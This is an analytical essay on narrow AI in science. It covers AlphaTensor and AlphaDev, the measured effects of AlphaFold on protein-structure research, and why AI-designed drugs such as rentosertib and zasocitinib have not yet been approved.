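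Choosing moves is the only task in a game of chess, so a human has nothing to contribute once an engine does it better. Most jobs involve several tasks, so people may still have something to contribute after a machine surpasses them at one.

### How far the methods travelled

DeepMind later turned two practical problems into games that a version of AlphaZero could play. The first program, AlphaTensor, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that computers perform constantly. Each move in its game represented one multiplication, so a shorter game meant a more efficient method.

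DeepMind reported in 2022 that AlphaTensor had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for the best method known before. The method works only in an arithmetic that uses just 0 and 1. AlphaTensor also found more practical methods, which multiplied large ordinary matrices 10–20% faster than common methods on particular chips.

The second program, AlphaDev, built sorting routines one machine instruction at a time, and its score depended on each routine's correctness and speed. In 2023, DeepMind reported that the routines were up to 70% faster for very short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The maintainers of a standard software library adopted the routines, so programmers everywhere can use them.

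These are real improvements, but their direct economic value is likely to be small. Suppose sorting long lists took up 10% of all computing, a made-up and probably generous figure. Making it 1.7% faster would save about 0.17% of computing. Since about 3% of American private business income comes from computers, the saving would be worth roughly 0.005% of output.

Both problems also had the advantages of a board game, since the legal moves were exactly defined and a program could check an answer with little computation. People still had to find problems like this and work out how to turn them into games. The method was therefore used more widely than Deep Blue's chips, but mostly on problems that resembled the games.

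A more optimistic view is that the games mattered mainly because they attracted money and researchers, and taught those researchers techniques they could use elsewhere. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told Fortune that playing chess seriously as a child got him thinking about how the mind works, which led him to AI. He told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that games are useful for research because they allow repeated practice at something that resembles real life. Hassabis (2026) argues in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo showed that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems.

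DeepMind later built AlphaFold, but Hassabis has an obvious interest in presenting the games as the start of something larger. AlphaFold also learned from protein structures that scientists measured in laboratories, not by playing against itself, so the team and its experience with neural networks probably carried over more than AlphaZero's method did.

The evidence that these programs drew investment into AI is weaker still. Google bought DeepMind for about $500 million in about 2014, two years before AlphaGo's victory, so the victory can't have prompted the purchase. The victory may have encouraged later spending, but neural networks were already improving quickly at recognising images and speech, so much of the talent and money would probably have gone into AI even if nobody had built a program to play Go.

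## What did AlphaFold change in biological research?

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which is directly useful to other people, unlike winning at chess. Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells, such as breaking down food and carrying signals, and a protein's shape largely determines what it can do. Biologists use the shape to work out how a protein functions, how it contributes to disease and where a drug could attach to it. If a narrow superhuman system could speed up science by itself, AlphaFold would be a good candidate.

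### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, called its structure. Finding the order of the amino acids is easy because DNA encodes it and machines read DNA quickly, but finding the structure is much harder. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) note that public databases contain hundreds of millions of protein sequences, but researchers have measured the structures of fewer than 0.1% of them.

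The most common way to measure a protein's structure in the laboratory is X-ray crystallography. A team makes and purifies the protein, grows it into a crystal, fires X-rays at the crystal and works out the structure from the pattern they produce. This takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, and many attempts fail. Mohnen and Gans (2026) report in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that a large American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 obtained structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected.

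Calculating the structure from the sequence would avoid all this, but a computer can't try every shape. In 1969, the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying them all at 10¹³ shapes a second would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has compared programs that predict protein structures. Entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a program puts close to the right place, and the judges had long treated a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Until 2016, the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

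### How AlphaFold2 works

AlphaFold2 starts from a protein's amino acid sequence and a set of related sequences from other species. The related sequences contain clues about which parts of the chain touch. Suppose the 20th and 75th amino acids sit next to each other in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the 20th larger, the protein may keep working only if the 75th becomes smaller. Over millions of years, the two positions tend to change together, which suggests they are close in the folded protein even though they are far apart on the chain.

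A neural network uses many such clues together to predict the position of every amino acid. AlphaFold2 can also use the experimentally determined structure of a similar protein as a template, but it works nearly as well without one.

AlphaFold2 produces a predicted structure and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. A score above 70 means the path of the chain is probably right at that point. A score below 50 often means that part of the protein has no fixed shape. AlphaFold2 tends to be less confident about proteins with few known relatives, because it has less information to work from.

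The network learned to use these clues from about 170,000 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive started in the early 1970s. It also trained on some of its own most confident predictions. Since the 1990s, structural biologists have had to deposit their structures in the archive before they can publish papers about them. Replacing the roughly 130,000 unique protein structures it now holds would cost about $13 billion, at $100,000 each. DeepMind didn't have to pay for any of these structures. Few other fields have such a large and consistent public record of results, so AlphaFold's success may be hard to repeat elsewhere.

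### What the predictions leave out

AlphaFold2 usually predicts one shape for a protein, but real proteins move and often change shape when they attach to a drug, DNA or another protein. An experiment can capture the protein in the state a biologist wants to study. DeepMind's later AlphaFold3 predicts the structures of some of these combinations.

Confident predictions can also be wrong in places. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones, in which around 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. Berkeley Lab, whose scientists worked on the comparison, describes such predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" that still need experiments to confirm the details.

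AlphaFold2 does not reliably predict the effects of mutations. Changing one amino acid out of several hundred barely alters the set of related sequences it uses to predict a protein's shape, so the predicted shape may hardly change even if the real protein stops working. DeepMind built a separate model, AlphaMissense, to assess mutations.

### Laboratories kept measuring structures

In July 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code and a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later, the database had over 200 million, which according to Kellogg Insight is 1,500 times the number of proteins that laboratories had characterised over several decades. If predictions could replace experiments, laboratories should have started doing fewer experiments.

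Hill and Stein looked for such a decline in the Protein Data Bank. They removed near-identical structures that teams had deposited in batches and proteins from the Covid-19 virus, leaving 61,638 structures from 2017 to early 2024. The number of new structures each quarter was almost unchanged after AlphaFold2's release, or perhaps slightly higher.

For over 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period, the team had collected its data after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects. Scientists also didn't clearly move to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly, since the average confidence score of the proteins they measured fell by only about one point.

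One possible reason experiments have not declined is that people who have spent years learning to measure protein structures want to continue, even if the results have become less useful. Many of them have tenure and can choose their own projects. Hill and Stein take this possibility seriously, but they found that *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* published papers with new structures at about the same rate as before. The journals' editors and reviewers presumably still found them valuable. Experiments could still decline if the models improve and scientists come to trust them more.

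There is also good evidence that AlphaFold2 made some experiments easier. X-ray patterns don't contain all the information needed to reconstruct a structure, so teams often use a similar known structure as a first guess. Before AlphaFold2, teams used this shortcut for slightly under half of the X-ray structures of proteins with no known relative. Afterwards, the share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, teams had started from an AlphaFold prediction for over half of the structures solved with the shortcut that had no close experimental relative, and for about 10% of the rest.

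### More research on neglected proteins

Most biologists who use protein structures don't measure them. To see whether the predictions affected these biologists, Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins in SwissProt, a database in which trained biologists link each protein to the important papers about it. Only 8% of these proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2. A prediction added little for those proteins, but for the other 92%, which Hill and Stein call unsolved, it was often the first good evidence of their shape.

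Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups changed between 2017 and 2024, leaving out papers that reported structures. Their basic model is:

Expected papers = exp(a + b × Unsolved + c × After + d × Unsolved × After)

Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure with proteins that did, before and from 2022 onwards, to measure the effect of AlphaFold's release. When they counted every paper for every protein it covered, they estimated that the number of papers on unsolved proteins rose 16% relative to solved ones (a coefficient of 0.150, converted as exp(0.150) − 1). When they counted only papers about a single protein, the relative increase was 25%. The gap widened over time and reached 35–40% by 2024.

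These increases are relative, because recorded papers fell for both groups. In the same estimates, c is −0.489, so the number of papers fell by about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones. Much of the fall may reflect the time SwissProt's staff take to add recent papers, which should affect both groups. The comparison can't show whether biologists did more research in total or just moved some of it from familiar proteins to neglected ones.

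Other evidence supports the claim that AlphaFold2 caused the shift. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers about solved ones. Hill and Stein also compared very short proteins with and without predictions, since DeepMind published none for chains of fewer than 15 amino acids. Research on those with predictions grew faster, although the estimated increase for 2024 ranges from twofold to 200-fold.

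A study of fertilisation in zebrafish shows how a prediction can help. The biochemist Andrea Pauli's team knew that eggs need a protein called Bouncer, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which had no known role in reproduction. The prediction led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and that Bouncer recognises the group. The team then did experiments to confirm this.

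Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research. They used ChEMBL, a database of over 24 million test results showing how strongly small molecules act on particular proteins. The estimated change for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones was about 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −22% to +34%, so a fairly large increase is still possible. ChEMBL also relies mostly on published research, and drug companies leave much of their testing unpublished.

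If the result is right, it could mean that structural biologists had already solved the structures of most proteins worth targeting. Hill and Stein doubt this, because drugs might work on as many as 4,500 human proteins and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that scientists first need to learn what the proteins with newly predicted structures do and whether they matter in a disease.

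### Did scientists move towards the unknown?

Mohnen and Gans followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. They measured each protein's coverage, the share of its amino acids that AlphaFold2 predicts with a confidence score of at least 70. If AlphaFold2 affected experiments, then experiments on proteins with high coverage should have changed differently after 2021 from experiments on proteins with low coverage.

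Full coverage increased a protein's experimental structures by 41% compared with no coverage. Among proteins that had a structure before 2017, the increase was 64%. But average coverage is 87%, so few proteins are near zero. Comparing the top and bottom quarters by coverage is more realistic, and gives increases of 14% and 21%, respectively.

Both estimates depend on adjusting correctly for other differences between proteins. In the raw data, total deposits rose most for the proteins that AlphaFold2 covers least. Mohnen and Gans attribute this partly to cryo-electron microscopy, in which scientists freeze many copies of a protein and photograph them with an electron microscope. The technique had been improving independently of AlphaFold2 and suits many large proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly.

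Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures, meaning structures for proteins that had never had one. They estimated a 31% decrease for fully covered proteins. Part of that decline probably started before AlphaFold2, because the same method also found a decline when they used a false release date of 2016. The first structures that scientists produced were more often for proteins similar to ones they had already measured.

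Much of the extra work examined familiar proteins in more detail. New shapes of proteins already in the archive became 41% more common for fully covered proteins, whereas completely new kinds of fold became 62% less common. Later AI systems, which will train on the archive, could therefore have better data on how known proteins move and what they attach to, but less variety.

According to Hill and Stein, Qian (2026) found that structural biologists turned away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts extremely well, especially if few other scientists needed the structures. Mohnen and Gans argue that this finding is compatible with their own results. A nearly perfect prediction may make an X-ray measurement unnecessary, while a good prediction can still make other experiments on the same protein cheaper.

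*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) is more optimistic about exploration. It sorts the proteins in the archive into groups with similar sequences and counts a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from its group more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold2, the novel share of new structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been had the earlier trend continued.

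The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicts confidently. This is consistent with AlphaFold2 having caused the change, but scientists who had already chosen an unfamiliar protein also had more reason to use and cite AlphaFold. The 4.4-point figure also depends on the assumption that the earlier decline would have continued at the same speed.

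Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern among papers that use structures without reporting new ones. By 2025, the share of these papers that dealt with genes whose proteins had no experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. This agrees well with Hill and Stein's result for basic research, although the two teams used different databases and methods.

### What AlphaFold's users did

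DeepMind often cites a larger figure, from a comparison between researchers. *AI in Science*, a report for the Innovation Growth Lab by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate. DeepMind's anniversary article *AlphaFold*, by Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), presents this as an increase of over 40% in "novel" structures. But the study's summary gives the figure for submissions in general, and reports separately that AlphaFold2 users' structures tended to be more unusual.

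Hassabis and colleagues call the study independent but don't mention that Google DeepMind supported it. The Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges the support and says it kept full control of the methods, analysis and report. Readers should know about the funding, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

A more serious problem is that people choose whether to use AlphaFold2. In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu (2026) found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to use it successfully in their research. Highly cited scientists may also have more staff, money and equipment, and would probably have submitted more structures even without it.

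Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to address this problem by matching researchers who had similar characteristics before adoption and checking that their careers had been developing similarly. But matching can't account for plans that don't yet show up in the data. Suppose two laboratories have each deposited four structures a year, and one wins a grant for an ambitious new project. It hires two people, starts using AlphaFold2 and deposits six structures the next year. The study would count the increase as part of AlphaFold2's association with output, although the grant may have caused most of it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson therefore present their results as associations.

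Individual researchers who built on AlphaFold2 published only 2.5% more papers. Their work was also 23–34% more likely to be cited in a patent, but researchers who adopted other recent advances in structural biology had similar increases. This suggests either that AlphaFold2 was about as useful as those advances or that productive researchers adopt all kinds of new methods.

### Why the results differ

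The studies appear to disagree partly because they compare different things:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | All new experimental structures before and after the release | Almost no change |
| Hill and Stein | Basic research on proteins without and with an earlier structure | 16–25% relative increase, reaching 35–40% by 2024 |
| Mohnen and Gans | Experiments on proteins with full and no AlphaFold2 coverage | 41% more structures, but no more first structures |
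| Sun and colleagues | Novel share of new structures and its earlier trend | 4.4 percentage points above trend |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who built on AlphaFold2 and other structural biologists | 45–49% higher rate of submissions |

Comparing proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well with those it predicts badly can show a large effect even if the total number of structures measured doesn't change. Suppose laboratories measure 1,000 structures a year, half of them for well-predicted proteins. If they move 100 experiments from the badly predicted half to the well-predicted half, they still measure 1,000 structures, but 600 are now for well-predicted proteins and 400 for badly predicted ones, a 50% difference.

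A large effect on AlphaFold's users can also be hard to see in the field's total output. Sun and colleagues found that about 20% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers that cited AlphaFold. If those teams produced 45% more because of it, they would otherwise have deposited about 14 structures for every 20 they did. The field's output would be only about 7% higher than without AlphaFold2, a difference that could easily go unnoticed among ordinary quarterly changes.

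The disagreement about exploration may stem partly from different definitions of a new protein. Sun and colleagues group proteins if at least 70% of their sequences match, while Mohnen and Gans use 50%. A protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a familiar one would usually count as new by the first standard but as similar to known proteins by the second. Scientists may therefore be measuring more proteins that are moderately different from familiar ones and fewer that are completely different. This wouldn't explain the whole disagreement, because Sun and colleagues interpret AlphaFold2 as most helpful where earlier evidence is scarcest.

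Despite these differences, none of the studies found that laboratories had generally stopped doing experiments. Most of the evidence suggests that scientists use predictions to choose, plan or complete experiments, and that AlphaFold2 changed which proteins they study. No study shows a large rise in the total output of structural biology or of biological research as a whole.

### How much of this is a transformation?

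A reasonable standard for transforming science would be that a broad field makes important discoveries much faster for years, without a matching increase in staff and money. In biology, those discoveries might include the causes of diseases or new drug targets (the molecules in the body that medicines act on). Making one measurement cheaper isn't enough, since many good instruments do that.

AlphaFold2 meets a lower standard because it changed how biologists work. It has given them a usable structure for most known proteins at almost no cost to them. John Jumper, who led its development, told Fortune (2025) that learning to use it is now "just a part of training to be a molecular biologist". Biologists seem unlikely to go back to working without it. That could make AlphaFold2 narrowly transformative for structural biology on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale.

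The case that AlphaFold had a larger effect starts with how many people use it. Hassabis and colleagues report that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used the AlphaFold database, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries. They also report that over 35,000 papers have cited AlphaFold and more than 200,000 have used elements of AlphaFold2 in their methods. Hassabis and Jumper won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, and David Baker won the other half for designing new proteins.

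Counts of papers and structures could miss much of AlphaFold's benefit. A biologist who avoids a year of failed experiments and uses the time to answer a harder question may still publish only one paper. AlphaFold also helped reveal the structure of apolipoprotein B100, the main protein in "bad" cholesterol, after researchers had failed to determine it for decades. That structure could be worth more than thousands of routine ones.

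But the usage figures show how many people tried AlphaFold, not how much faster they made discoveries. The Nobel Prize doesn't measure AlphaFold's effect on the rest of biology either, since it recognised a remarkable solution to an old problem.

The number of predictions is an even weaker measure of AlphaFold's effect on research. Hassabis and colleagues write that producing over 200 million structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years. At $100,000 each, the structures would have cost $20 trillion. Nobody would have paid that, because most of those proteins interest very few people. Even in SwissProt, which favours important proteins, only 14% of entries had a linked paper between 2017 and 2024 about something other than the protein's structure.

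The effects seem to be growing. Hill and Stein's estimate for basic research was highest in 2024, and Mohnen and Gans's estimate for total structures was roughly double its average by 2025. AlphaFold2 has changed little since 2021, so this growth is consistent with biologists needing time to make use of it. But Sun and colleagues found that adoption among structural biologists was already levelling off. Further gains will therefore depend more on what people do with the predictions, including slow laboratory work to find out what thousands of little-known proteins do.

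## Why has AlphaFold not yet produced an approved medicine?

Most medicines work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does, so drug companies should benefit from a free database of protein structures. But more than five years after DeepMind released AlphaFold2, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

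It may be too early, because a new drug usually takes more than a decade to develop. Or a lack of known protein structures may never have been what held drug development back. If it's too early, many medicines based on AlphaFold should arrive in the 2030s. Some will still arrive if the bottleneck is elsewhere, but the total number of new medicines won't rise much.

### From a target to an approved drug

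A drug project usually starts when researchers choose a target, a protein that they think drives a disease. They often choose it because of published evidence that the protein matters in sick mice or rats, and much of this evidence is unreliable. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes a review of 57 company projects, more than two-thirds of which ended because of major discrepancies with published data. Another team could reproduce the main findings of only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies, although scientists disagree on exactly what counts as reproducing a result.

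Chemists then look for a molecule that attaches to the target and adjust it until it is strong enough, lasts long enough in the body and does not act on other proteins. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* cites an industry estimate that only one or two of every 10,000 substances made in laboratories become medicines.

Next, researchers test the best molecules in cells and animals. Animal results are a poor guide to what will work in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* followed up 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries and found that a fifth had led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs whose outcomes it could classify, regulators had approved only three as new drugs for the injury studied, and another four with caveats.

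A drug that gets this far enters three phases of human trials. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, measured how often drugs pass each phase, using records of over 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. The table compares their results with the FDA's general guide, as AIAIAI.FYI summarises it, and with an analysis of 7,455 drug programmes by the trade group BIO and two partners:

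| Stage | People | Typical length | Pass rate (FDA) | Pass rate (BIO) | Pass rate (Wong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I: is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% | 63% | 66% |
| Phase II: does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 31% | 58% |
| Phase III: does it work better than the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% | 50% | 59% |
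| From the start of Phase I to approval | | | | 9.6% | 13.8% |

The last two columns count a drug as passing Phase III only if a regulator approves it. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, which reports BIO's analysis, calls Phase II the "killing ground" for new drugs. Wong and colleagues' figure for Phase II is much higher, probably because they assume a drug passed Phase II if it appears in Phase III with no record of an earlier trial. The older method gives an overall success rate of only 6.9% on the same data.

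About 10% is a reasonable estimate of the overall success rate, but the rate varies a lot by disease. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4% of cancer drugs succeeded, compared with 33.4% of vaccines for infectious diseases. Some failures were business decisions, since a company can drop a drug after a successful trial.

Phase II and Phase III trials typically take 6.7 years in total, according to *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*. If the whole process takes 12 years, that leaves about five for choosing a target, designing a molecule, testing it in animals, Phase I and the regulator's review.

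Trials are also expensive. The same article estimates that testing one drug for the nerve disease ALS in 160 people costs $21.2 million. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of $670.8 million for all three phases, including the costs of failures and capital. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* estimates that the whole process costs over $1–2 billion per drug, with about three-quarters of that spent on drugs that fail.

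### What a structure can and can't do

A protein structure is most useful for designing a drug molecule. It shows chemists where the molecule could attach to the protein and which changes might improve the fit. It can also help them keep the molecule from attaching to similar proteins elsewhere in the body, which prevents some side effects.

Knowing a protein's structure helps much less in predicting whether changing the protein will help a patient. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* uses her comparison to argue that AI is getting better at making keys, but that most drugs that fail in trials fit their targets well but have the wrong targets.

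Toxicity depends only partly on structure. A molecule may attach perfectly to its target and still harm the liver, because the body breaks it down into something toxic or because the target also has an important function there.

Recruitment and regulation don't depend on protein structures. To find out whether a drug works over a year, a company has to find enough patients and treat them for a year. Regulators then need time to review the results. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data on $4B psoriasis bet* (2026) notes that the Japanese company Takeda announced successful Phase III trials of its psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, in December 2025. The FDA is giving the pill a faster priority review, but Takeda doesn't expect a decision until the first quarter of 2027.

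### One year saved, or twice the success rate

These other steps limit how much time AlphaFold can save. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop and AlphaFold removes a full year of structure work. Development would then take at least 11 years, a saving of at most about 8%. The saving would be smaller if the team could have done other work while waiting for the structure, and zero if the protein already had a good experimental structure.

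Now suppose researchers get better at choosing targets and the success rate doubles to 20%. A company would need to test five candidates per approval instead of ten. If each candidate costs $100 million to test, the company would save $500 million for every drug it gets approved.

The example slightly understates AlphaFold's potential value, because a good structure can also raise the success rate by helping chemists design a safer or more effective molecule. The size of that effect matters most, and the time saved in the laboratory doesn't measure it.

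Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, said that AI could cut average development time from 12 years to about eight within a decade, and that he hoped it would raise the success rate in human trials from 8% to 12%, according to Hindustan Times. The higher success rate would produce 50% more medicines from the same number of candidates. That would help patients enormously, but it's far less than the end of all disease within a decade, which Hassabis has suggested AI could help achieve. Narasimhan has no obvious reason to be pessimistic, since he sits on the board of the AI company Anthropic and Novartis works with Hassabis's drug company.

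### Better tests or more molecules

Protein structures had already become much easier to determine before AlphaFold. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) notes that determining a structure by X-ray crystallography took at least 1,000 times fewer hours of work than it had 50 years earlier. Each chemist could also make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules as before, and testing molecules against a protein had become ten times cheaper. Yet the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010.

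Their explanation is that companies got faster at testing molecules, but their tests didn't get better at predicting what would happen in patients. They measure a test's quality by its correlation with the results in patients, ρ. A perfect test has a ρ of 1 and a useless one has a ρ of 0. In the simplest version of their model, test scores and results in patients both follow a bell curve, so:

Expected result in patients = ρ × test score

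Suppose a company tests 1,000 molecules and keeps the one with the best score. Test scores and results in patients are both measured in standard deviations above the average molecule, and the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.4. A molecule needs a score of about 3.09 to be in the top thousandth, so its expected result in patients is 0.4 × 3.09, or 1.24. Testing 10,000 molecules instead raises the cut-off to about 3.72 and the expected result to 1.49. Improving the test so that ρ is 0.5 raises the expected result more, to 1.55, even with only 1,000 molecules.

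Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 often mattered more than a tenfold increase in testing. When ρ is very low, testing more molecules barely helps. Adding more tests doesn't fully make up for poor ones. In one comparison, a single test with a ρ of 0.9 required screening 14 molecules for every good one found, while a series of three tests with a ρ of 0.6 required screening 70.

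They also suggest that the tests may have got worse because good animal models of a disease tend to lead to good treatments, which leave companies with less reason to work on that disease. The diseases that still need new drugs are increasingly those without a good model.

This last part is a hypothesis. Companies don't give patients the molecules that fail a test, so they rarely know the test's ρ, and nobody can easily check whether the average quality of tests has fallen. Tougher regulation and competition from existing drugs may also have made research less productive, and productivity might have fallen even faster without cheap protein structures. But the calculation is a good reason to doubt that AlphaFold alone will greatly increase the number of medicines. It helps companies find molecules that attach to a protein, which improves their chances in patients only if that protein is the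 right one to target.

### Can chemists rely on predicted structures?

At first, it wasn't clear whether AlphaFold2's predictions were accurate enough even for designing molecules. A small error in the predicted shape of the pocket where a drug attaches can make a good molecule look as though it won't fit.

In 2024, Jiankun Lyu and colleagues tested whether predicted protein structures work as well as experimental ones in virtual screening, in which a program tries to fit billions of molecules into a protein's structure and ranks them. Earlier studies had suggested that predicted structures worked worse. In Rockefeller University's *AI could accelerate drug discovery. But only if we can trust it*, Lyu says his team found the two kinds equally reliable for finding molecules that attach to the two drug targets they examined.

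Lyu estimates that a predicted structure could significantly speed up a project in about a third of cases, by up to a few years compared with measuring a new structure. If it saved three years in a third of projects, the average saving would be one year per project, the same as in the invented example. But two targets are too few to show how often predictions would work as well on others.

AlphaFold3, released in 2024, can predict the structure of a protein with a small molecule attached, which is closer to what drug designers need. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, set up in 2021 and Hassabis runs. Isomorphic has since acknowledged that AlphaFold3 can perform poorly on structures unlike those in its training data, and that understanding structures alone "was not sufficient" for designing drugs on a computer.

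In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a successor for its own use, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). The company reports that:

- IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold3 on a test of how small molecules attach to proteins, for the cases least similar to its training data.
- It predicts how tightly a molecule will attach more accurately than the best physics-based methods, at a fraction of the time and cost.
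- It can find new places for a drug to attach using only the protein's amino acid sequence.

These are the company's own results, and nobody has independently replicated them, according to The Pharma Letter. If they are correct, IsoDDE fixes some of AlphaFold's main weaknesses as a design tool. But all three results are about how molecules and proteins fit together, not whether the protein causes the disease.

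### Isomorphic Labs has yet to test a drug in people

Hassabis first said Isomorphic Labs would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026, he moved the date to the end of 2026, CNA reported in *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. Late in November, according to Hindustan Times, the company said only that it was in late preclinical development and "gearing up for clinical trials".

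Investors have kept funding Isomorphic Labs despite the delay. The company raised $600 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (Reuters, 2026). It announced a further $5 billion on 17 November 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) describes the two 2026 rounds as the largest in biotechnology that year.

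A delay of a year or so is common in drug development and is weak evidence of whether the drugs will work. But it suggests that better predictions haven't made the remaining laboratory work quick, even for a company with plenty of money and privileged access to the technology. Isomorphic Labs also plans to spend some of the new money on understanding how diseases work and building its own capacity to run trials, two of the main inputs that AlphaFold doesn't provide.

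### AlphaFold's part in the most advanced AI drugs

Two other drugs, which the press often presents as proof that AI can discover medicines, are much closer to approval, but AlphaFold does not appear to have contributed to either.

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine credits one of its AI programs with choosing the drug's target, the protein TNIK, and another with designing the molecule (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). The chemists also worked from an experimental structure of part of TNIK with a molecule attached.

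The company tested rentosertib in a Phase IIa trial, a small early version of Phase II, with 71 patients in four groups. After 12 weeks, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The trial mainly tested safety and had only about 18 patients in each group, so chance could account for much of the difference. A drug that appears to help over 12 weeks may also have little effect over several years.

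A Phase III trial of rentosertib should give a much clearer answer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, the trial will compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics, measuring how fast their lung function declines. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the main results are due around October 2029. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if everything goes well.

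Zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, is further ahead. In two Phase III trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 2.5 times as many patients as Sotyktu, an approved pill that acts on the same protein, TYK2.

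People dispute whether AI designed zasocitinib. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with machine learning and software that simulates the physics of molecules. Nimbus's head of research said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for it. Hindustan Times quotes Ramy Farid, whose company Schrödinger supplied the software, as saying that people hadn't heard about the drug "because we weren't calling it AI". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, before DeepMind released AlphaFold2 in July 2021, so AlphaFold2 could not have contributed to its discovery.

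Zasocitinib is nevertheless good evidence that better molecular design can matter a lot. Its makers designed a better molecule for a target that another company had already shown was worth pursuing, and patients did better. AlphaFold's successors could plausibly help companies do this more often. That benefit is more limited than finding treatments for diseases that nobody understands, and many companies already compete for it. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 drug programmes against each of the world's eight most popular targets, according to Hindustan Times, and expects AI to make the crowding worse.

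### Too early, or the wrong bottleneck?

The lack of an approved medicine is almost no evidence against AlphaFold. Zasocitinib will have taken about seven years from discovery to the FDA's decision. At that pace, a drug discovered on the day DeepMind released AlphaFold2 would get its FDA decision in 2028. A project that started that day by choosing a target would take until about 2033, based on the usual 12 years.

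But the two explanations overlap. It's too early mainly because trials take years, and trials are one of the bottlenecks AlphaFold doesn't remove. Even if AlphaFold leads to many good medicines, patients will get them slowly unless something else speeds up testing.

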